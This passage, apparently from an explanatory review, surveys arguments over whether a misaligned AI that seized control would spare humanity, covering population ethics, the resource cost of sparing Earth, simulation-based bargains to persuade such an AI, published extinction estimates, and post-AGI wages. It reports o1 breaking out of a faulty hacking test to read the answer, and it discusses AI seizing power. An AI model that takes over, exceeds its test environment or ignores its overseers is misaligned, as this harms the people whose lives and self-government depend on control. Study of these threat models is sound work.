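However, some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from the resources of other stars if technology could stop ageing. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. How much these people would lose if humanity survived without control depends on how much good the extra resources could do them. Ten trillion stars divided among eight billion people is 1,250 stars each, but an equal share of the Sun's output alone would give each person more than 2,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses now. If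 extra resources become less useful as people get more of them, as money does for the very rich, people who kept the Sun would lose little by not having the other stars. Bostrom warned that future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers without any such decline. In that case, losing the stars could be an enormous loss even on a person-affecting view.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper, takes up the interests of existing people again. His simplest model compares never building superintelligence with building it immediately. People have an average of 40 years left without it. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an expected 1,400 years. If the probability that it kills everyone at once is *x*, building it increases life expectancy when

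(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result relies on the very long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be one in three.

In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while safety work reduces the danger from AI, but some die of other causes in the meantime. A 3% discount rate on future years usually favours waiting longer, and so does assuming that an extra decade matters less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. In the basic timing model, the best delay is usually under ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. For many settings in his more detailed models, Bostrom recommends moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

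In 2003, the philosopher argued that one percentage point of safety justified waiting 10 million years, but in 2026 he found that large risks are often worth taking to save a few years. He hasn't necessarily changed his mind, because the earlier result counts everyone who might ever live and the later one counts only people who already exist. The 2026 paper explicitly leaves the wider perspective for future work. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

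The 2026 model also illustrates how little control can matter on a person-affecting view. It measures years of life and their quality. Suppose an AI took over and let people live out their usual 40 years at their usual standard of living. The model would show no loss compared with never building superintelligence, though everyone would have missed the chance of living to 1,400. Anyone who thinks losing self-government is bad in itself would have to add that to the calculation.

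*Average utilitarianism* ranks outcomes by the average welfare per life, so unlike totalism it can rank two outcomes with the same total differently. A *v* of 0.01 might mean that the AI created 1% as many beings as possible, each as happy as a comfortable human, or that it created as many as possible, each with only 1% of that welfare. Leaving aside people who lived in the past, the average is as high as in comfortable survival in the first case and 100 times lower in the second. If AI minds could be much happier than humans, average utilitarianism would favour extinction. The ten billion humans could hardly affect the average, because AI minds would outnumber them by at least 100 billion to one unless each AI mind was extraordinarily happy.

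Average utilitarianism has few defenders, partly because it implies that if everyone alive were in agony, creating more people in slightly milder agony would be an improvement.

Under *bounded value functions*, each extra life adds less value than the last, and the total never exceeds some maximum. Let *n* be the number of good lives, and suppose their value is *n*/(*n* + *K*), where *K* is the number of lives that yields half the maximum. If *K* is a billion, ten billion people achieve 91% of the maximum. Extinction with *v* = 0.01 achieves almost 100%, so it still ranks above comfortable survival, but someone offered comfortable survival for certain would refuse any gamble on extinction with *v* = 0.01 that had less than a 91% chance of success. If *K* is 10^25, far more lives than all the stars could support in this example, the formula behaves almost exactly like total utilitarianism.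 The conclusion depends almost entirely on *K*, and nobody has a good way of choosing it.

Putting an upper limit on value also has strange consequences. If enough distant aliens are already living well, the universe may be close to the limit, and saving humanity would add almost no value. Beckstead also argues that someone whose values have such a limit must be extremely risk-averse when things are going very well and extremely risk-seeking when they are going very badly.

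*Discounting* gives later benefits less value. At 3% a year, welfare that arrives in 1,000 years counts for about 1.5 × 10^-13 of the same welfare today, which almost cancels out the advantage of ten trillion stars. Light takes far longer than 1,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so welfare from distant stars would be discounted even more. Bostrom said in 2003 that his argument could tolerate discounting only at a tiny rate. The standard objection to discounting is that a person's suffering is just as bad when it happens later, and Bostrom noted that utilitarians commonly reject discounting for this reason.

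### Acting without knowing which view is right

One common way to choose between outcomes when unsure which moral theory is right is to multiply the value each theory gives an outcome by the probability that the theory is true. Suppose someone gives total utilitarianism a 1% chance of being true and a person-affecting view 99%. If one good life counts equally on both theories, extinction with *v* = 0.01 gets a weight of 10^19 from total utilitarianism, and survival gets about 10^10 from the person-affecting view. The method therefore favors extinction by a factor of about a billion, even though this person thinks total utilitarianism is almost certainly false.

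Many people would take that as a reason to distrust the method. An alternative is to imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to its probability, and its delegates bargain. In this example, the totalist delegates would lose almost nothing by reserving the Sun for humanity, since it is one ten-trillionth of the stars, and they could ask in return for a say over everything else. The views need not conflict about how to divide the universe once it is safe to do so.

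The totalist delegates and the delegates for people now alive conflict about risk and timing, which can't be divided that way. The totalists would wait thousands of years for a slightly better chance of a high *v*, but everyone the other delegates represent would die during the wait. A compromise would have to set a length of delay, and neither side would get most of what it wanted.

### Objections to total utilitarianism

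The best-known objection is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Total utilitarianism implies that, for any population of very happy people, some far larger population would be better even if its members' lives were barely worth living. A machine civilisation of 10^23 members with such lives could therefore rank above ten billion flourishing humans.

Beckstead replies that every alternative also has to give up something that seems obvious, and he uses Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox to show this. Suppose that in world A, ten billion people each have a welfare of 100. World A+ has the same people plus another ten billion, living separately, with a good but lower welfare of 40. In world B, all 20 billion have 75. A+ seems no worse than A, since it only adds people who are glad to be alive. B seems better than A+, because it has more total welfare and no inequality. Yet many people think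 A is better than B. If "better than" is transitive, the last two judgements imply that A is better than A+, which contradicts the first.

Beckstead mentions five further results of this kind by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. They show that no theory can preserve all our convictions about populations, so a single ugly implication isn't enough to refute a theory. But they support total utilitarianism only indirectly. Someone could just as reasonably conclude that nobody should risk the lives of everyone on Earth on any theory of population ethics.

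Person-affecting views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by not counting possible people, but this makes it hard to explain what is wrong with policies that harm the distant future. Almost any major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations entirely different people exist. If a policy made the world miserable in 300 years, nobody living then could complain that it had made them worse off, because without it they wouldn't have existed. Beckstead concludes that such views face extreme difficulties and can't plausibly defeat the case for shaping the far future.

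Another objection is that a theory seems detached from reality if it ranks a 1 in 50 billion chance of *v* = 0.01 above the certain survival of everyone. Beckstead takes this problem more seriously than the other objections. The simplest assumptions that support his thesis imply what he calls fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. He argues that rejecting fanaticism conflicts with other principles that seem very obvious, and says he has no solution. He advises continuing to use the inconsistent principles "tastefully" until somebody finds a better set, but gives no rule for deciding when a probability is too small to act on.

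Defenders also question the intuitions behind these objections. Beckstead notes that people respond poorly to large numbers, care more about identifiable victims than statistical ones and neglect small changes in probability. All of this would lead them to undervalue the far future. His point weakens the objection that the totalist ranking feels wrong, but it gives no reason to trust the estimate of *v*, which determines the ranking and which no one can check.

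Carl Shulman's objection to utilitarianism on the Effective Altruism Forum applies directly to giving AI control. He argues that human morality includes both a theory of which outcomes are best and practices that let people with different values live together, and that most forms of utilitarianism leave out the practices. An agent with unchecked power that followed one of these forms, he says, would be required to bring about outcomes ruinous for nearly everyone now alive. In the worked example, for instance, a totalist AI that could use the Sun to support even slightly more welfare than humanity did would have a reason to replace humanity, however comfortable people were and however much they objected.

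Beckstead says that when he calls one future better than another, he means only that its consequences are better for the world in general, setting aside other moral considerations. So a person could agree that extinction with *v* = 0.01 contains more welfare than comfortable survival with *v* = 0 and still think it would be wrong to kill eight billion people to bring it about. This makes the ranking much easier to accept, but the ranking alone isn't enough to decide what anyone should do.

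## Whether AI in control would bear the cost of keeping people alive

Many critics agree with Soares that an AI with total power and no reason to keep people alive would let them die. But they argue that even a very slight reason would be enough to save people, because an AI that could reach billions of galaxies would give up almost nothing by leaving humanity one planet.

Keeping people alive would take some share of all the resources an AI could ever use. The AI would spare people if it were willing to give up more than that share for their sake. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be willing to give up nothing for people, or to give up resources for something that only resembles people. Christiano and Greenblatt think the share needed is so small that a willingness to give up one part in several billion could be enough.

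### What sparing people would cost

Keeping people alive would hinder an AI mainly by delaying its industrial expansion. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, expects the delay to be probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, also guessed it would be closer to a month than a year. He thought the much faster AI progress MIRI expects would imply a delay of only hours or days.

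A delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. According to *The expanding universe* (2017), nearer and nearer galaxies pass beyond the cosmic event horizon, the limit of how far anything sent from here can ever reach. By the time the universe is 100 billion years old, every galaxy now more than about 92 million light-years away will be beyond it.

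The yearly loss follows from the size of the region still within reach. *A Map of the Universe* puts about 6 × 10^22 stars in the observable universe, which has a radius of 14 gigaparsecs, or about 46 billion light-years. Radio signals sent from Earth will only ever pass about 2 × 10^21 of these stars. The reachable region therefore has about one thirtieth of the volume and, taking the cube root, about a third of the radius, or 15 billion light-years. Measured in today's distances, its edge moves inwards by one light-year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about

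3 / (15 × 10^9) = 2 × 10^-10.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| **One day** | one part in 2 trillion |
| **One month** | one part in 60 billion |
| **One year** | one part in 5 billion |

Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing people, and the loss from a delay of a month or a year falls within that range. Greenblatt's figure was probably well under a billionth, and a year's delay would lose only a fifth of a billionth. Their agreement suggests that neither made a large error, though both presumably started from the same physics.

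The result is fairly robust. If the AI's probes travelled at half the speed of light, they could reach only half as far, but their range would also shrink half as fast, so the share lost would be the same. Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits. A star like the Sun lasts about ten billion years, so a year's wait wastes about one part in ten billion of its fuel. Including this would raise the total loss by about half.

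The resources needed to keep people alive also depend on what the AI preserves. Greenblatt thinks it could probably keep the whole Earth habitable with less than a billionth of its resources. It could save a little by boiling the oceans and keeping people in shelters, and much more by scanning their brains and running them on computers, which might take a trillionth. An AI whose *w* fell between those two amounts would destroy the Earth after scanning people's brains.

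### Why a low price doesn't create a motive

Yudkowsky's 2024 MIRI essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues against the idea that AI would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the sky, so an AI that enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere would lose that share of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger that much, but he won't unless he wants to.

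Yudkowsky adds that if AI did care about people, they wouldn't need much of the solar system to be safe. Eight billion human bodies need only about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Keeping people alive would therefore take modest resources, but an AI that didn't want to do it would be unwilling to give up even those.

The essay also explains why Yudkowsky expects AI to use all the energy it can get. In a hacking test, the target that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a way into the system running the test, started a new copy of the target and read the answer from that copy's logs. Yudkowsky argues that companies will keep training AI to be this persistent because persistence solves hard problems. That is a good reason to expect AI to be ambitious, but not to expect it to be indifferent to human survival, since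 an AI that pursued every goal this thoroughly might also act thoroughly on a slight wish to keep people alive.

In the discussion under *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, one commenter objected that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity. Another put the total at about $100 million. That is 0.06% of his $170 billion fortune, a share more than a million times larger than the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. It would therefore have been correct to infer from Arnault's wealth that he would give a little to the less fortunate.

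Yudkowsky can answer that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen. Even if Arnault gave $77 each to random projects until his money ran out, he would fund fewer than three billion, and far more projects are possible. Likewise, an AI would need some special reason to choose humanity.

Some commenters thought an AI that took over the Earth would have a reason to provide for humans in particular. People would be asking to keep something they already had, and the AI would have to do something about them, whereas it need never consider most other uses of its resources. Another commenter imagined a future model replying that its many predecessors deserved planets at least as much as humans did. But if the AI gave each claimant one part in 60 billion of its resources, it could satisfy 60 million of them with a tenth of one per cent of the total.

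Another commenter distinguished between caring a little and caring enough. If AI were turning the planet into solar collectors, air and food would no longer be free, and an AI willing to pay one dollar for a person's life wouldn't buy that person a space habitat. In other words, *w* must exceed *c*. The cost calculation suggests that an AI with cosmic ambitions wouldn't have to care very much. An AI with only the solar system to gain would have to care more, because the gap in the Dyson sphere would reduce its income by a fraction of 4.5 × 10^-10, over 20 times the fraction that an AI able to reach other galaxies would lose from a month's delay.

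Yudkowsky says he meant to refute only one bad argument, that AI would keep people alive because doing so would take few of its resources. He succeeds, because an AI with no reason to keep people alive might not use even a few resources to do it. His critics' better argument is that AI would probably have a reason.

### Preferences left over from training

Christiano points out that humanity would happily spend more than a trillionth of its resources (about $100 a year) on many causes. People protect forests, try not to kill animals they don't much care about, and respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks that most minds have messy preferences, and that an AI could easily come to care a little about the civilisation that built it. In his view, the evidence might justify a probability as low as 50% that an AI would care this much, but not as low as 10%.

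In an exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that training might favour kindness at least as strongly as evolution did, because AI models learn by imitating people, who are often kind, and developers reward the models for seeming kind. Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents of human history that might explain why humans are kind to strangers. Christiano answered that if so many different accidents can each produce kindness, it probably isn't rare. He found one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives before people were clever enough to see past them, while developers keep training AI as it becomes more intelligent, which could remove any kindness that got in the way.

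Soares repeated his worry that AI would care about people in a way they wouldn't welcome. Christiano replied that normal kindness includes checking whether the other party objects. If one species tried to help another and heard that its help was as bad as murder, he said, it would try something else. By the end, Soares had conceded some ground on extinction, but not on whether the future would be good. He had moved somewhat towards expecting that a random misaligned AI would keep existing people around and warp them in some direction it preferred, rather than kill them.

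Greenblatt's estimates are for cases where misaligned AI has already taken over, and a reader of the notes argued that this makes concern for people unlikely. If developers had given the AI a concern for people that survived its becoming superintelligent, it probably wouldn't have taken over. So the takeover is evidence that such concern is missing or badly distorted. The reader put the chance of useful concern left over from training at about 1%.

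This objection is sound, but it doesn't justify such a low number. A parent can care about a neighbour's children and still push past them to save their own. Likewise, an AI could want control of the galaxy far more than it wanted to obey its developers, and still slightly prefer that they live.

Tests on current models can't settle whether an AI in control would bear the cost of keeping people alive. A researcher could ask a model to choose between pairs of outcomes thousands of times and infer how much it valued human lives against other things. This might reveal a strong preference, but the researcher couldn't practically ask enough questions to distinguish a weight of one in 60 billion from zero. The model would also be far weaker than one able to take over the world, and its developers would have trained it to give acceptable answers.

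### Payment from elsewhere

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if someone else would pay for it, as in Soares's example of aliens who buy stored brain states. It might also spare them to protect its reputation. One commenter on the sunlight essay argued that an AI that killed its creators would make a bad impression on any powerful civilisation it later wanted to trade with. Another replied that a superintelligence would regard people as a type of rock, and wouldn't expect its peers to hold destroying rocks against it.

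Greenblatt thinks that even a tiny fraction of other civilisations could be enough to save humans if they spent a non-trivial share of their resources on it. His reader answered that general kindness would not be enough. The aliens would have to care so much about the loss of humans in particular that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it. The reader gave this route a 5–10% chance.

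People couldn't secure the same protection by making a deal with the AI beforehand. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word, and that it would have no reason to devote a substantial fraction of the universe to people. The first argument applies here, but the second has little force because a month's delay wouldn't take up that much.

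The strangest proposal involves payment from humans in other possible worlds. Rolf Nelson suggested a version in 2007, and Bostrom later discussed the idea under the name "anthropic capture". Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, sets it out in detail:

1. In some worlds, humanity builds AI that shares its values and goes on to settle much of the universe.
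2. That civilisation runs many simulations of societies that are about to lose control of AI. They are convincing enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over.
3. If the simulated AI leaves people alone and permanently commits itself to doing so, the simulators give it ten real planets. If it doesn't, it gets a computer server to run on at best.
4. An AI that takes over in the real world can't tell whether it is in a simulation, so it spares people in case it is.

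Let *p* be the probability the AI gives to being in such a simulation. If sparing humanity costs it one planet in reality and earns ten in a simulation, sparing people is the better bet when

10*p* > 1 − *p*,

which holds for any *p* above one in eleven.

Ten planets would be too small a reward if Greenblatt and Christiano are right about the delay. An AI that expected to get 2 × 10^21 stars would lose one part in 60 billion of them, or more than 30 billion stars, by waiting a month. It wouldn't do that for ten planets unless it was almost certain that it was in a simulation, so the people running the simulations would have to offer far more. Suppose that people lose control in *r* worlds for every one in which they keep it. Those who keep it must then promise about *r* parts in 60 billion of everything they have to make sparing people worthwhile for the AI. Running more simulations would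 let them offer a smaller reward in each, but the total would stay the same. If *r* is 1,000, they would need to give one part in 60 million, which is still a small share. If *r* is above 60 billion, they would need to give more than everything they have.

Soares has suggested that *r* might be that large. He thinks the state of the world may already settle the outcome, so that humanity would have needed a long run of lucky coincidences to win. If it needed 75 coin flips to land the right way, *r* would be about 4 × 10^22, and the winners couldn't buy the losers even one star. Matolcsi finds such odds hard to believe, and adds that one can count possible histories from 200 years ago rather than from today, which would have given chance much more time to produce a world that handled AI well.

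Soares also doubted that the winners would want to give up planets for this bargain. Matolcsi answers that a small group could provide them from its own share, and he pledges to join it. He admits that a total utilitarian would refuse, because the bargain saves fewer planets in a bad world than it gives up in a good one.

The scheme therefore works only if the AI takes the possibility of simulation seriously, thinks that simulators who reward mercy are more common than those who reward something else, and commits to mercy before it becomes clever enough to test whether its surroundings are simulated. A commenter on the sunlight essay compared arguments of this kind to Pascal's wager, since one can also imagine a simulator with the opposite wishes. Matolcsi answers that descendants of humanity have an obvious motive to simulate this period and to favour humans. That makes mercy somewhat more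 likely to be rewarded, but few people would want to rely on it.

### When a slight preference isn't enough

Competition between AI systems could greatly increase what an AI loses by keeping people alive. Suppose two AIs have equal industries, each doubling every month, and will divide the universe in proportion to their size. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up half as large as the other. Its share drops from a half to a third, a loss of about 17 percentage points. That is roughly ten billion times what an AI with no rivals would lose by pausing for a month. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

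The AI systems could avoid that loss by agreeing to protect the Earth together, since each would then lose the same month and keep its share. This depends on whether they can make and enforce agreements. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could gain a decisive lead quickly.

Impatience has a similar effect. If an AI discounted the future at 3% a year, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it hoped to gain by about 0.25%, more than 100 million times the physical loss. Greenblatt notes that such an AI would also be less dangerous in some ways, because it would care less about a takeover whose benefits were years away and would be more willing to accept a deal from people.

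An AI with only a slight preference for keeping people alive might also never act on it. People and organisations are bad at acting on extremely minor priorities unrelated to their other work, and Greenblatt thinks it plausible, though unlikely, that an AI would have the same problem.

An AI would have to care much more about people to avoid the remaining dangers. One is Christiano's worry that a weak AI would kill people to win a conflict. Several rogue systems could each cause mass deaths while trying and failing to win. But an AI might need human allies for a while, which would give it a reason to keep deaths low. Once established, it could make itself safe from people with few resources. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its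 resources.

AI could also have preferences that are bad for people. Because its training data is full of humans, it might come to want something from them in particular, such as rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it. It might also want to turn the Earth into a data centre. A commenter on the sunlight essay complained that people who expect AI to care slightly about humans rarely mention that this could lead to outcomes worse than death. The complaint is fair, because needing few resources makes it easier for AI to act on any preference about people, including a cruel one.

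### How Greenblatt gets to 25% and 50%

Greenblatt combines these considerations into rough odds, assuming that misaligned AI has seized effectively all power. He counts people as dead if AI changes them beyond recognition without their informed consent, but not if they willingly move their minds to a computer. He defines extinction as everyone being dead within 300 years as a result of the takeover.

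He begins with deaths from industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive and a 20% chance that something such as a race or impatience defeats it. The chance that a slight motive exists and works is therefore

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or about 70%. He also gives a 30% chance that AI cares much more, by which he means more than one part in a thousand. That lowers the 20% to about 15% and raises the result to 72%. Some AI systems may not want to expand quickly at all, which adds a little more. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

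He then adds the other two causes:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **Industrial expansion** | 15% | About 14% of people, on average |
| **AI that wants people dead or altered** | 4% | A further 4% chance that many die |
| **The takeover itself** | 5% | About 20% of people, on average |

The extinction figures add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. Treating the causes as independent gives roughly the same number. Expected deaths are therefore

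0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51,

or about half of humanity.

The arithmetic is consistent, but the result depends most on the initial 85% chance that AI would care at least slightly about people. Greenblatt agrees with Soares that people would die if AI had no motive to keep them alive. Greenblatt's reader put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10–15%, which raises the chance of extinction to roughly 85–90% before counting the other causes. So the two can agree about how much AI would give up by sparing people, the effect of races and the danger of the takeover, and still reach opposite conclusions.

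Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. Some people's estimates have also changed a lot. One commenter on Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-in-three chance that it would then kill everyone, for a 33% chance of extinction given a takeover. The commenter later lowered the first figure to about 20%.

### Christiano's and Levin's numbers

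In 2023, Christiano put the chance of AI takeover at 22%, with 15 percentage points from systems that humans build and 7 from later systems that AI builds. He estimated a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, with 11 percentage points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars.

Christiano's 22% for a takeover and 11% for most people dying from one are both unconditional, so dividing the second by the first gives about a 50% chance that most people die if a takeover happens. This matches the 50% chance of billions of deaths that he gave in his reply to Soares. The result is approximate because some takeovers could come after the ten years that the 11% covers. The 11% is also for most people dying, not specifically for extinction. Christiano warned readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said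 he might answer 33% one day and 66% another.

In a LessWrong post responding to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin expects AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 29% chance that humans go extinct or survive only as a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of humanity, and a 63% chance that it kills less than 1%.

One of his reasons is that people who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately, and either they would win or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. He also expects human defences to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until the enemy defeats it. He loosely compares this to air crashes. About half of the accidents that kill anyone kill everybody on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

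Levin is persuasive about an AI that is only slightly stronger than humanity. An AI strong enough to boil the oceans could probably disarm people without killing them, and would have a reason to if it slightly preferred that they survive. Levin's last argument is harder to dismiss. He says that when present AI systems defy people, it is usually because they have lapsed into a deluded or malicious persona, and such a system might kill everyone even if this badly damaged its own interests. Calculations about distant galaxies would then do little to predict its behaviour.

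Levin says his three probabilities imply that an AI takeover would kill 89% of people on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. But those probabilities also cover futures without a takeover, and he appears to get 89% by counting only the futures in which more than 1% of people die. If AI kills about half of humanity in the 8% case, average deaths across all futures are 33%, and dividing that by the 37% chance that more than 1% die gives 89%. This leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody, which are what we should expect if keeping people alive takes few of an AI's resources. If such takeovers made up 10 points of the 63% chance that no more than 1% die, the average would fall to about 70%.

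| Estimate | Covers | Deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Greenblatt** | Takeovers only | 50% of people, on average | 25% |
| **Christiano** | All futures | 11% chance that takeover kills most people | No separate figure |
| **Christiano, divided by his 22%** | Takeovers only | About 50% chance that most people die | No separate figure |
| **Levin** | All futures | About 33% of people, on average | At most 29% |
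| **Levin, divided by 37%** | Futures where over 1% die | 89% of people, on average | At most 78% |

Levin's extinction figures are upper limits because he counts a surviving remnant in a zoo as extinction. Greenblatt's estimate assumes an AI takeover, so comparing it with figures for all futures requires multiplying it by the chance of takeover. Using Christiano's 22% for that chance gives about a 5.5% chance that AI takes over and everyone dies, and about a 16.5% chance that AI takes over and somebody survives.

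## Whether people can keep an income and rights once their labour is not needed

If no AI seizes power but people stop being useful workers, their survival depends on income such as wages, dividends and pensions. Kulveit and colleagues thought people might eventually be unable to feed themselves, but Duvenaud admitted he had no decisive story for why they would lose their last bit of income. Economists and bloggers have since argued about whether they would.

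### Why there could always be work but not a living wage

The optimistic case rests on comparative advantage, the principle Salib and Goldstein used to argue that AI might trade with people. The economics blogger Noah Smith applied it to the whole labour market in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He argues that everyone is relatively best at something, even if they are worse than everyone else at everything.

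Smith gives an example with AI on his blog, Noahpinion. Suppose that in an hour, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The total is $1,000 if the AI sees the patient and the human does nothing, but $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, so the human keeps the job despite producing a fifth as much value as the AI would in it.

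This explains why someone would hire a person, but not whether the person could live on the pay. Suppose energy is the only scarce resource. A worker needs 100 units a day for food, heating and everything else, and an AI can do an hour of the same work using 5 units. No employer will pay the worker more than 5 units an hour, so an eight-hour day earns at most 40 units, which is at least 60 short of what the worker needs.

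Matthew Barnett makes the same objection in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade, and 40 units is better than nothing, but Barnett points out that the principle is compatible with any wage, however low. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one.

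Smith's essay contains a partial answer, which he emphasised when he reposted it in 2026. He had claimed only that well-paid jobs were possible, provided something limited the amount of AI without also limiting people. His main candidate for that limit is computing power, which people don't need to stay alive. Suppose chips are so scarce that an hour on one could earn 30 units elsewhere. An hour of the AI's work then costs 35 units, including 5 for energy, and the worker can earn up to 280 in an eight-hour day. To earn the necessary 100, the worker needs 12.5 units an hour, so the scarcity of chips has to add at least 7.5 to the energy cost.

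Chips probably would not stay so scarce. If they earned much more than they cost to make, companies would make more of them until the gap closed. Smith expects bottlenecks to persist because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little. But the cost of a computation has fallen enormously over the same decades because each new factory produces far more computing power.

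Smith accepts that if energy were the only limit on computing power, starving people to run more AI could make economic sense. He notes that agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving local households short, and that cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. In both cases, distant buyers could pay more than local people. He therefore favours legal limits on how much land and energy data centres can use. He and Barnett both think the main danger is that AI will outbid people for land and energy, so they disagree less than their titles suggest.

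### How far and how fast wages could fall

Barnett uses a standard equation for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital (machines and buildings), and *W* is land. AI that can do any job adds to *L*, and people can build more *K*, but *W* is fixed. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of *m* while technology does not change, wages fall by a factor of *m*^*c*, where *c* is the share of income that goes to landowners.

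With *c* at 5%, a thousandfold expansion cuts wages by only 29%, which a 41% improvement in technology would offset. So scarce land is unlikely to impoverish workers quickly unless *c* rises a lot, which could happen if AI needed the same land as farms and had no good substitute for it. Barnett thinks innovation may well keep wages up for many years after AGI, but not forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, nothing offsets the scarcity of land. He guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045 and a two in three chance by 2125.

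Wages could fall sooner if AI workers multiplied faster than the factories and railways they need. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this possibility. In the model, the economy needs many different tasks done, and machines take over the simpler ones first. Initially, this helps workers, because machines make the economy richer and human labour is still the bottleneck. But once there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need, the surplus workers compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage drops to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

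Wages can collapse well before machines can do every task. If machines can do a share Φ of tasks, labour stops being scarce when capital per worker is below Φ/(1 − Φ). Korinek and Suh's simulations start with Φ at 61%, which puts this threshold at about 1.6, and with 4.6 units of capital per worker. If capital per worker stayed at 4.6, wages would hit their floor once machines could do 82% of tasks. With the values used in the simulations, that floor is about 36% of the starting wage.

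| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| **Business as usual** | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising |
| **Baseline AGI** | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| **Aggressive AGI** | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| **Bout of automation** | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

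Since wages rise before they collapse in the 20-year scenario, a period of rising pay wouldn't prove that workers were safe. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that labour's falling share of income accounted for 16% of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019, and that more automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries studied. That fits the early rise in Korinek and Suh's curve but offers little reassurance about the later collapse. A collapse isn't necessarily close, however. In the extreme case of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030 and wages for cognitive work are 11.5% below where they would have been without AI, but wages in other occupations grow faster.

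Korinek and Suh also find that a fixed resource such as land makes the outlook worse. If the resource receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and they eventually settle at 0.14 units rather than the floor of 0.5. The model doesn't include the cost of living, so it can't show whether a person could survive on either wage. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. Enough of these jobs might keep labour scarce and wages growing, but people would have to keep choosing human workers even though they cost more than machines.

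### Living on what people own

Low wages needn't make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because they will have income from investments and other sources. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

The optimistic argument is that people could become much richer even if their share of the economy became very small. If they owned 1% of an economy 1,000 times larger than today's and received 1% of its output, their income would be ten times what the whole world produces today.

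This holds only if land and energy don't become much scarcer for people. A bigger economy can make more cars and medicines but not more land, so when people compete for land, their share of income matters more than the economy's size. If 5% of all income goes to rent on natural resources, people with 1% of income could rent at most a fifth of those resources. If all income goes to rent, they could rent only 1%. Whether that would feed humanity depends on how much food an acre can grow.

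In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put natural resources' share of income at around 5% now. They expect it to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, though it may stay low for a long time. Owning enough land to live on would give some protection, since rising rents wouldn't force the owner out. But most people own a house rather than a farm, and much of a house's value comes from the building and from being near other people. For the price of the median American house, about $411,000, someone could buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

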